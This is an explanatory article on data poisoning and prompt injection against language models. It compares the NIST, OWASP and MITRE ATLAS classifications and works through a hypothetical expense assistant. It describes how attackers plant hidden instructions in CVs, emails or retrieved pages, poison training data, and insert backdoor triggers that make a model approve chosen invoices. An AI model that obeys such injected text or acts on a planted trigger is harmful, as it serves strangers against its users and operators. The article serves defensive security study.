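# Data Poisoning and Prompt Injection: Two Classes of Attack on Machine Learning Systems and How They Differ

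## How a language model is trained and used, and where outsiders can reach it

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them, although neither its operator nor its user authorised them. Only data poisoning changes the model itself. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them.

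A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually written θ, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on the context, c, which is all the text available to the model when it produces an answer. The model draws each new token from the distribution p_θ(next token | c), adds it to c, and repeats. Data poisoning alters θ through the training data, while prompt injection alters c. Any copy of a poisoned model has the corrupted θ, but a corrupted c has an effect only while the injected text is in the context, though that text can later be added again.

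### The training pipeline and its data

A developer begins with random parameters and a very large body of text. During pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. For a text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it increases the sum of the terms log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Developers can use so much text because the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. For example, a base model may continue a question with more questions.

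Most of the training text comes from the public web. The Olmo 3 models show this unusually clearly because their developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), academic PDFs, program code from GitHub, and Wikipedia. The developers' crawler gathered 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after filtering for duplicates, spam, personal information and poor quality. A shorter second stage of 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and about 6% of it was synthetic question-and-answer material derived from Reddit. Reading the pre-training text at 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would take a person about 37,000 years, so programs sort it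 and people look at samples.

Commercial developers disclose less, though Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act now requires them to publish a summary of their training content, chiefly so that people with copyright or data-protection claims can pursue them (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). A security auditor would want more detail, because the summaries give kinds of source and broad ranges of size but hardly ever name an individual site. Still, two of them show that strangers wrote a good part of each model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, partners, private datasets, and text that earlier OpenAI models generated. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training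 Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has much the same list and adds datasets from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data.

Post-training follows pre-training and turns the base model into an assistant. Its first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example requests paired with good answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes pre-training as using a huge amount of low-quality text and the later stages as using a small amount of high-quality text.

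Next comes learning from human feedback. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lays out the usual sequence:

1. Annotators look at alternative answers to the same request and mark which is more helpful or accurate.
2. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
3. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

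A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. They then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score can come from a checkable result, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests, instead of human preferences.

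Post-training data comes from a smaller group of people, who are better known to developers, but some of them are outsiders. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers engaged through data-work platforms to select preferred answers. OpenAI may also train on what individual users type into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs, and Anthropic may train on chats that users have reported with a feedback button or otherwise allowed it to use.

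A company that wants its own assistant usually starts with a finished model. It either downloads the parameters or pays to send requests to the developer's servers, and it may then fine-tune the model on its own records. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building for generative AI. The company therefore uses a model whose training data it has never seen. It also has to trust whoever supplied the model, since someone could have tampered with the parameters directly, an attack known as model poisoning.

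### What a model has in front of it

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed until someone trains the model again, so anything specific to a conversation has to reach the model through its context. In a modern system, the context holds much more than the user's question. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history among its contents.

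The system instructions, or system prompt, are text that the application's developer places ahead of the user's words. They specify the model's task and what it should avoid. The user normally doesn't see them.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds external data to a model's context. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant. A user asks for a firm's net income in a certain quarter, gets a figure, and then asks about operating cash flow. Software searches a store of documents, finds the firm's results announcements and copies them into the context, alongside the system prompt and the earlier exchange. The model then answers using all of this text. Much of RAG's appeal is that an operator can update the information the model uses by changing a document, without retraining, but anyone else who can change a document can also alter that information.

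Tools are functions that let the system act, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox or running code. The developer describes them to the model, which can write a request to use one, and ordinary software carries out the request. In an agent, this happens in a loop. Software calls the model, performs the requested action, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again until the task is finished. Each turn can bring in new text, which influences the action in the next turn. An agent that misreads a web page may therefore send a message or delete a file, while a chatbot that misreads it gives a bad answer.

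Agent memory is a file or database of notes that the system saves and puts back into later contexts. Saving a note does not train the model or change its parameters θ, so the note affects the model only when software loads it into the context.

### Why instructions and data share one stream

The system prompt, the user's question, a fetched document, a tool's output and an old note all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this. There is no separate channel for instructions, so an attacker who can write to the data can put instructions in it. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it.

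*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains where the comparison stops holding. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can use parameterised queries to ensure that it never interprets a value as a command, whatever the value contains. A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, with no underlying distinction between instructions and information. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the system to approve it. Both the recruiter's request and the candidate's line are text about what to do with the CV.

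Developers label the parts of a context, with markers for the system prompt and the user's turn, and train models to give some parts priority over others. But the labels are themselves tokens, and training gives the model only a tendency to follow that priority. Supervised fine-tuning also works against it, because its purpose is to make a model respond to instructions. David C regards such measures as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone without them. He concludes that there may never be a complete cure. He infers this from how the models work, and tests are needed to measure how far particular defences reduce the problem.

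### An expense assistant

To see the entry points, suppose a company runs an assistant that handles its employees' expense claims. The company bought the underlying model from an outside developer and fine-tuned it on past cases, each consisting of a claim, its receipts and letters, and a finance officer's decision. The company's staff wrote the system prompt. The assistant uses RAG to fetch passages from a policy library of travel rules, tax guidance, and price lists from hotels and travel agencies. It also saves notes about recurring suppliers and unusual cases in its memory.

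The assistant works as an agent on the company's expenses mailbox. Employees forward receipts there, and hotels and suppliers send invoices directly. The assistant can answer mail, write to its memory and approve claims below a set amount. Larger claims go to a person.

| Where text enters | Outsiders who may have written some of it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The bought-in model's pre-training data | Anyone who publishes on the web or in public code repositories | The parameters, before the company buys the model |
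| The bought-in model's post-training data | Annotators, contractors and users of the developer's products | The parameters, before the company buys the model |
| Past cases for fine-tuning | Hotels, suppliers and anyone else whose letters are in the files | The parameters, when the company fine-tunes |
| Policy library | Hotels, agencies and public bodies whose documents the company has added | The context, when a search fetches the passage |
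| Incoming mail | Anyone who has the address | The context, when the assistant opens the message |
| Memory | Nobody directly, but notes can repeat text from mail or the library | The context, in later sessions |

The table has no row for the system prompt, because only the company's staff write it. It also has none for employees' own requests, because employees are the system's users, and a dishonest one who tried to manipulate the assistant would be attacking from inside. The receipt that an honest employee forwards counts as incoming mail, since a stranger wrote it.

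The six entry points differ greatly in how easily outsiders can reach them. Sending an email costs nothing and takes effect within minutes. Getting a page into a developer's web crawl is also cheap, but the page is mixed with trillions of tokens from other sources, and months may pass before a model trained on it goes on sale. Past cases fall between the two. An invoice that a supplier sends today might end up in next year's fine-tuning data, if the company keeps it and trains again.

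### The parts of a threat model

Whether any of these openings is dangerous depends on who might use it. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can control. A claim that an attack or defence works means little unless all three are specified.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals that attackers of generative AI may have. Breaking availability means disrupting other people's access to a system or its functions, as when the expense assistant stalls on every message. Violating integrity means making the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it is meant to produce, as when the assistant approves a claim it should have refused. Compromising privacy means getting at restricted information, which could be the training data, the model's parameters, or something the system can look up, such as a colleague's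 hotel bills. Enabling misuse means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, for example to obtain harmful material that the model would normally refuse to produce. NIST's parallel taxonomy for predictive systems, such as image classifiers and spam filters, has only the first three goals.

The list of attacker capabilities for generative AI has four entries. Training data control is the ability to add or change some of the training data. Resource control is the ability to change documents, pages or messages that a deployed system will read. Query access is the ability to send requests to the model and see its answers. Model control includes the ability to change its parameters. In the table above, the first three rows are openings for training data control, and the mail and the policy library are openings for resource control.

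Attackers fall into three categories according to how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries and see the responses. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know a model's architecture but not its parameters, or have the parameters but not the training data. If the expense assistant runs on a model that anyone can download, a supplier could study that model without knowing the company's past cases or its system prompt, which would make the supplier a gray-box attacker.

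Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces a system already offers for normal use. White-box attacks depend on very strong assumptions, and researchers run them mainly to test a system against the worst possible attacker. They also include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Success rates from white-box and black-box tests therefore measure different things, even for the same model.

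## How the published taxonomies define and divide the two attacks

### Where the categories came from

The oldest division in the field separates attacks on training from attacks on a trained model. Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed it in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), when security researchers worried mostly about spam filters and intrusion detectors among learning systems. They called an attack causative if the attacker influences the training data, and exploratory if the attacker targets the trained system without influencing training. They also classified attacks by whether they let harmful inputs through (integrity) or cause so many errors that the system becomes useless (availability), and by whether they target particular inputs or all inputs.

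Data poisoning is causative in this scheme. Prompt injection did not exist when the scheme was published, and it fits the exploratory category only loosely, because Barreno and colleagues had in mind attackers who probe a finished model to learn what it gets wrong, whereas someone who injects an instruction gives the model a different task.

Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Backdoor attacks came in 2017, when Gu and colleagues showed that an image classifier could learn to link a small patch added to an image with a class chosen by the attacker.

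Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, named prompt injection in September 2022 in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He chose the name because the attack resembles SQL injection. Shortly before, the data scientist Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which text from a user made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the task set by the developer's prompt. In early 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues pointed out, in *Not what you've signed up for*, that the injected text need not come from the user. They called this variant indirect prompt injection, and most of the indirect techniques in NIST's taxonomy go back to their paper.

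By then researchers had been subdividing poisoning for about sixteen years, which probably explains why NIST has several terms for poisoning and only two main ones for prompt injection.

### NIST's five dimensions and its numbering

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (the threat model described earlier). By stage, they divide attacks into training-time and deployment-time attacks, which is Barreno's division under plainer names. They also split the whole taxonomy by type of system into predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to inputs, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

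The predictive half has six capabilities. Three of them, training data control, model control and query access, also appear in the generative half. Testing data control is the ability to alter the inputs that a finished model will classify, and source code control is the ability to change the training program or a library it uses. The sixth, label limit, means that the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples, so it is a restriction rather than a capability.

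Each class of attack has an identifier beginning with NISTAML. The first two digits after the point show a goal or group: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for the supply chain. Data poisoning, however, keeps the number NISTAML.013 under both availability and integrity. Model poisoning has three numbers (.011, .026 and .051), depending on the goal and on who supplied the model, so anyone who searches a security database for only one of them will miss part of the category.

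NIST published this edition in March 2025 and replaced the file on April 1 to correct the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures. On June 3 it noted an error on the page with the predictive half of the index and said it intends to fix the error in a future revision. As of early December 2026, NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues still had the March 2025 edition and listed no successor.

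### The kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning degrades a model on most or all inputs. In the 2008 work on spam filters, a filter trained on spam padded with words from ordinary mail began to block legitimate messages. A simple method is label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels training examples, though Vassilev and colleagues note that this may require a large percentage of the data. Availability poisoning is fairly easy to notice because a developer who tracks the model's accuracy will see it fall.

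Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of inputs the attacker picked in advance. Some researchers have widened the target to a subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features. In a backdoor attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the inputs beforehand and can add the trigger to any of them later. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks on predictive systems as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment, where the trigger has to appear.

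Availability poisoning of the expense assistant's past cases would make it misjudge claims of every kind. Targeted poisoning might make it approve invoices from one hotel. If it had a backdoor, it would approve any invoice that carried a certain mark and handle the rest correctly, so a finance officer who checked a sample of ordinary claims would find nothing wrong.

Clean-label poisoning overlaps with these kinds because it is defined by a limit on the attacker, who controls training examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this threat model realistic and give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service, but an outside process such as antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious. Targeted poisoning is mostly studied in this setting, since an attacker who controls the labels can simply insert mislabelled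 examples. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoors.

The generative half of the index has no clean-label entry. This is probably because the labels in pre-training come from the text itself, so whoever writes the text also writes the labels. Clean-label poisoning could still apply to later training stages, such as when an outsider writes a request and a paid annotator writes or ranks the answers.

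Model poisoning works through model control. In predictive AI, researchers have studied it mainly in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send harmful changes. In generative AI, the usual worry is that a supplier will offer a maliciously designed model for others to build on. NIST's glossary is slightly inconsistent about the term. The entry for model poisoning refers to control of the parameters, but the general entry for poisoning attacks describes model poisoning as modifying the training process.

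The distinction between targeted poisoning and backdoors is also less clear in the generative half. Vassilev and colleagues' example of targeted poisoning is a model that produces bad summaries whenever a request contains a particular word or phrase. Under their own glossary this is a backdoor, because the behaviour depends on a pattern in the input. Targeting one photograph is plainly different from adding a patch to any photograph to fool an image classifier, but with a language model the chosen topic and the trigger phrase can be the same words. A user may then trigger the behaviour by accident, even if the attacker has no access to the finished system.

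### The kinds of prompt injection

NIST starts from a broader category, the direct prompting attack, which is any attack by a system's main user through query access. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which the user's instructions appear in the same context as a more trusted prompt, such as the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party uses resource control to change something that the system will read, and the main user is often the person harmed.

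Vassilev and colleagues describe three goals for indirect attacks. An attacker can disrupt availability, for example by planting an instruction that stops a chatbot from using its search tool. Integrity attacks can make a system write false summaries, recommend fraudulent products, or, if it is an agent, carry out the attacker's task instead of or alongside the user's. Privacy attacks make a system leak information it can reach, such as the contents of a mailbox. The index lists the fourth goal, misuse, only for direct attacks, which makes sense because the person who wants forbidden help is normally the one typing.

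NIST gives each of the two main kinds of prompt injection its own identifier, but the labels are confusing. NISTAML.018 is listed in the index as "Prompt Injection" but marks the chapter on direct prompting attacks, some of which are not injections by NIST's definition. Indirect prompt injection has a separate identifier, NISTAML.015, even though the glossary defines it as a type of prompt injection.

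### Why only the generative taxonomy includes prompt injection

Poisoning can affect any model that learns from data an attacker can influence. This includes both spam filters and chatbots, which is why NIST's taxonomy uses the same identifiers for data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning in both of its halves.

Prompt injection works only on models that take instructions through their input. A conventional image classifier takes no instructions; its training fixes its task, which is to assign each picture one of a set of labels. An attacker who controls the picture can still cause a wrong label, and NIST calls this attack evasion. Evasion and prompt injection both happen at deployment and leave the model's parameters unchanged, but evasion can only make the classifier perform worse at the task it was trained for.

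The division therefore depends on the kind of model, not the kind of task. Vassilev and colleagues mention that people also use generative models for predictive work, such as judging whether a review is positive. The recruiter's system in David C's article did a predictive task, scoring CVs, but was open to injection because it used a language model. A company that replaces an old classifier with a prompted language model becomes exposed to prompt injection even if the task stays the same.

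### OWASP's ranked lists

NIST's taxonomy is for people who need precise terms. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, writes for people who build software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks, some of which involve no attacker. The 2025 edition, dated November 2024, briefly defines each risk. Under its definition, prompt injection occurs when user prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This is much broader than NIST's definition because a user could cause such a change by mistake.

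OWASP also defines poisoning more broadly than NIST does. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulation of data used for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (the conversion of text into lists of numbers that software can compare). OWASP classifies poisoning as an attack on integrity, while NIST includes availability as well, though OWASP does list degraded performance among the results. The entry also covers malware hidden in model files and users who accidentally reveal confidential information that later appears in a model's answers. In two of its five example scenarios, the attacker uses prompt injection to bias a model or insert misleading data. A count of poisoning incidents based on this entry would therefore include some events that NIST puts in other categories.

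OWASP (2026) published the next edition on August 3, 2026. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, compared it with the 2025 list entry by entry:

| Entry in the 2026 edition | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Confidential data that leaks through answers, logs, tool requests or other channels |
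| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Damage that becomes possible because a model has too many functions, permissions or freedoms |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Compromised models, data, add-ons or platforms from other parties |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Tampering with data at any point where a system takes it in or reuses it, and with models |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model |
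| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | False or misleading output that people or software then rely on |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Extraction of the system prompt or other text that users should not see |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Flaws in the similarity search that decides what a model reads |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Unsafe use of a model's output by other software |

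Poisoning and supply chain each fell one place, but only because excessive agency rose above them. Supply chain still ranks directly above poisoning, so the change is not evidence that experts now take poisoning less seriously.

Both entries grew in scope. According to Respan, prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. Poisoning now includes fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour, and tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, which NIST classifies as indirect prompt injection. OWASP kept the number of categories at ten by putting new attacks into old entries, so the same name can cover different attacks in different editions. The entry numbers are even less stable. LLM04 meant data and model poisoning in 2025 and means supply chain in 2026, so a security report that cites a code without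 the year is ambiguous.

### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions of the OWASP list ranked entries by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, Respan reports, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It could classify 6,639 of them, about 86%, and these counted for a quarter of the ranking, with the vote counting for the rest. OWASP (2026) presented the change as a test of expert judgement against real incidents, but it is only a weak test because the vote can outweigh the incident data where the two disagree.

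Prompt injection ranked first for the third time, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on the number of incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the low count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare. Classification could also affect the totals. When an injected instruction leads an agent to leak a file, the case could reasonably be counted under prompt injection, information disclosure or excessive agency.

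First place on the list therefore mainly reflects what practitioners fear and doesn't measure how often the attack happens. One reason they fear the attack is that it has no complete fix.

OWASP also runs a separate guide, the AI Exchange, which groups threats by life-cycle stage. The result is close to Barreno's original division. The guide lists prompt injection under *2. Input threats*, with evasion and other attacks on a deployed system, and data poisoning under *3. Development-time threats*, which covers the environment where people prepare data and build models.

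### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. Its two main levels are tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points in an operation, and techniques, which are ways to achieve those aims. For example, a copy of the data hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists searching for published analyses of a system's weaknesses as a technique under the reconnaissance tactic. ATLAS is therefore suited to describing a whole operation, in which poisoning or injection may be one step among several.

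The ATLAS catalogue changes much faster than NIST's taxonomy. In October 2025, MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques concerning agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and mentions version 5.4.0, from February 2026.

ATLAS divides poisoning by what the attacker does and leaves out most of NIST's distinctions between effects. Poison Training Data covers tampering with a dataset or its labels. A separate technique, Publish Poisoned Datasets, covers releasing a corrupted dataset for others to train on. csbygb's study notes, *MITRE ATLAS*, give the example of a widely used face dataset that a company might download to train a recognition system, unaware that someone has altered the images. The description of Poison Training Data mentions backdoors as something the attacker can exploit later.

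ATLAS divides prompt injection into direct and indirect forms, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added one called "Triggered". The name can be confused with the trigger in poisoning, which is a pattern that activates behaviour trained into the parameters. A triggered injection in ATLAS is planted text that takes effect when an event, such as a user's action, causes an agent to process it, and the model's parameters may be clean.

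OWASP's 2026 edition includes its own mapping to NIST and ATLAS. The table below matches the three schemes by their definitions and gives the capability that NIST ties to each class. The ATLAS names follow the 2025 releases.

| Attack | NIST identifier and required capability | OWASP entry | MITRE ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning in general, including availability poisoning | .013; training data control | LLM04:2025, LLM05:2026 | Poison Training Data; Publish Poisoned Datasets |
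| Targeted poisoning | .024; training data control | Same entry | No separate technique |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023; training data control, plus testing data control in predictive AI | Same entry | Part of Poison Training Data |
| Clean-label poisoning | .012, or .021 for backdoors; training data control without control of labels | No separate mention | No separate technique |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051; model control | Same entry as data poisoning, with some overlap with supply chain | Manipulate AI Model; Publish Poisoned Models |
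| Direct prompt injection | .018; query access | LLM01 in both editions | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct |
| Indirect prompt injection | .015; resource control | LLM01 in both editions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, and in some cases Triggered |
| Jailbreak | .018; query access | LLM01 in both editions | LLM Jailbreak |

The three taxonomies agree that data poisoning and prompt injection are different attacks. They agree much less on how to subdivide each one, and NIST's subtypes of poisoning have hardly any counterparts in the other two. A company that reports its risks using OWASP's list cannot tell from the poisoning entry alone whether it faces a model that performs badly on all inputs or one that fails only on a single supplier's invoices, and it would look for those problems in quite different ways.

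### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

According to SC Media, OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to ignore its safety protocols altogether. Both terms describe attacks in which a person types something that makes a model misbehave, and many people use them interchangeably.

Willison disagrees in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), where he restricts prompt injection to attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety restrictions built into the model itself, and a person can try it on a model with no application around it. He worries that a developer who thinks prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing may decide that it doesn't matter, and then give the same model access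 to private email.

NIST's glossary is closer to Willison's definitions than to OWASP's. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack in which untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, and a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to bypass output restrictions. Under these definitions, neither category contains the other. Someone who jailbreaks a model with no system prompt has not performed prompt injection, while an employee who talks the expense assistant into approving a private dinner has done so without asking for dangerous material. A user who overrides a system prompt to get forbidden output has done both.

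But Vassilev and colleagues do not keep to this. They describe an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override the system prompt. They also list jailbreaking as a technique of indirect prompt injection, although their glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the main user, which rules out indirect injection. MITRE lists jailbreaking as a separate technique but describes it as something an attacker achieves with a carefully made prompt injection.

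Willison's separation is more useful for most purposes, because prompt injection concerns whose instructions the model follows, while jailbreaking concerns what output the attacker wants. A model can be excellent at refusing to explain how to make a weapon and still forward an invoice when a stranger's email tells it to, since forwarding an invoice doesn't look harmful. A low success rate for jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model resists injection, and a study that pools the two attacks may report an average success rate that doesn't reflect the rate for either.

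### What reviews of the research have counted

Nobody has a complete count of this literature. Vassilev and colleagues note that one preprint server received more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and they do not try to cover them all. Narrower areas are easier to review.

NIST took its classification of poisoning attacks largely from Cinà and colleagues (2023), who reviewed more than 100 papers published over about fifteen years in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. They found that many attacks assumed an unrealistically powerful attacker, and that the more sophisticated methods took too much computation to test on large models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the field had inherited its terms from work on classifiers and that these terms did not fully suit models that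 generate text. The overlap between targeted poisoning and backdoors in NIST's generative taxonomy is an example.

Research on prompt injection is newer than research on data poisoning, and reviewers have paid a good deal of attention to defences. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia et al., 2026) covers 88 studies and adds categories to NIST's taxonomy to fit them all in. The review includes defences against jailbreaking as well as prompt injection, so 88 is not the number of studies on prompt injection alone.

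Vassilev and colleagues also identify gaps in the research. Apart from one method that required control of a large share of the training set, researchers had tested the main clean-label targeted attacks only on images. Most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, so it is unclear how well they work on text. Research on agent security was still at an early stage in March 2025. They also complain that papers on poisoning and evasion defences lack reliable benchmarks and start from different assumptions, so their results often cannot be compared.

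## What each attacker must control, and the cases that fall between

### What the attacker must control and know

Data poisoning requires control over training data, direct prompt injection requires query access, and indirect prompt injection requires control over resources the model reads while in use. Query access is the easiest to get because operators give it to every user.

Resource control can be almost as easy. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) distinguish passive delivery, in which the attacker publishes text and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends the text to the system, for example by emailing an address that an assistant handles. Passive delivery fails if the system's search never returns the page.

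Attackers can sometimes gain control of training data fairly easily. Vassilev and colleagues point out that many datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, so in most cases no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. They conclude that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of a public dataset. That attacker would still not control the rest of the data or the developer's filters.

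Greshake and colleagues also describe a case that fits neither kind of prompt injection well. A user copies text from a website into a chatbot, unaware that the site's owner has added an instruction to it. The instruction arrives as the user's own input, so it is not indirect injection under NIST's glossary, but it isn't direct injection either, because the user is not the attacker. Grouping it with indirect injection makes more sense, since the user is the victim.

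Data poisoning attacks vary widely in how much the attacker must know. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the 2008 attack on spam filters assumed an attacker who knew the training algorithm, the training data and the model, while label flipping can work without any of this. Prompt injection usually requires little knowledge. Greshake and colleagues argue that it takes less skill and money than backdoor attacks and almost no knowledge of the model. An attacker using indirect injection must still guess what the system will read and what it can do.

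Attackers also differ in how soon they find out whether they succeeded. A direct attacker sees each answer and can try again within seconds. Someone who sends an email to an assistant may never see the result, and someone who poisons pre-training data may wait months without learning whether the developer kept the text. A test that allows hundreds of attempts with immediate feedback is therefore a better model of direct injection than of the other two attacks.

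### When the attack takes effect

Data poisoning happens before or during training and causes harm after deployment. A direct injection works immediately, in the attacker's own session. Indirect injection can also involve a long delay, because a page may sit on the web for a year before an agent opens it. A delay between planting text and causing harm therefore does not distinguish poisoning from indirect injection.

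In NIST's taxonomy of predictive AI, a backdoor attacker needs training data control to plant the trigger and testing data control to use it later. The parameters are changed during training, but the attack can still fail when the attacker tries to use the trigger, so the common claim that poisoning happens only at training time doesn't describe the whole attack. An operator who has unknowingly bought a backdoored model may avoid harm by restricting who can send it inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also mention proposals to detect triggers and counteract them as they arrive.

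NIST's list of capabilities for generative AI does not include testing data control, so an attacker needs another capability to deliver a backdoor's trigger. In one example from Vassilev and colleagues, a poisoned model produces restricted output whenever someone submits a certain word or phrase. To use this backdoor, the attacker needs query access, as a direct injector does. If the trigger arrives in a document or an email instead, the attacker needs resource control. A supplier who had planted a backdoor in the expense assistant would send the trigger on an invoice, through the same mailbox that an indirect injector would use. Unlike an injected instruction, which can work on a clean model, a trigger works only if the model has learned to respond to it.

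Some backdoors require less control than this, because ordinary users may type the trigger by accident. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the training program's source code can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data, particularly when a company has outsourced its training. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, a chapter of its AI Exchange guide, includes a form of model poisoning with no training stage, in which an intruder alters the parameters of a live system.

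### How many people it reaches and how long it lasts

Poisoned pre-training data can affect everyone who uses the resulting model, including customers of companies that built products on it. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually affects one company. A direct injection affects one session, though the attacker can reuse the same words elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues note that some direct attacks transfer between models.

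The reach of an indirect injection depends on how many systems read the text. An email reaches one mailbox, while an often-retrieved web page could reach far more people than a poisoned fine-tuning set. Injected text could also spread by itself if it made an email assistant send copies to everyone in the user's address book, behavior that Greshake and colleagues compare to a computer worm.

The attacks are easier to tell apart by how long they last. Poisoning lasts as long as the changed parameters do, and further training may not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by a later user and additional safety training.

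The threat from indirect prompt injection can outlast a session, because the page or document containing the injection remains in place and the next user's search may fetch it again. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, writes that the threat from prompt injection exists only while a session is active, which is right for most direct injections but understates the risk from indirect ones.

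### What traces it leaves, who suffers and what removes it

A direct attacker's words stay in the operator's logs, often under a named account that the operator can close. An indirect attacker leaves text in a document or message, where people can find it if they know where to look. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may hide injections in parts of a resource that users don't see, and that the effects on a system's answers may be too subtle for users to notice.

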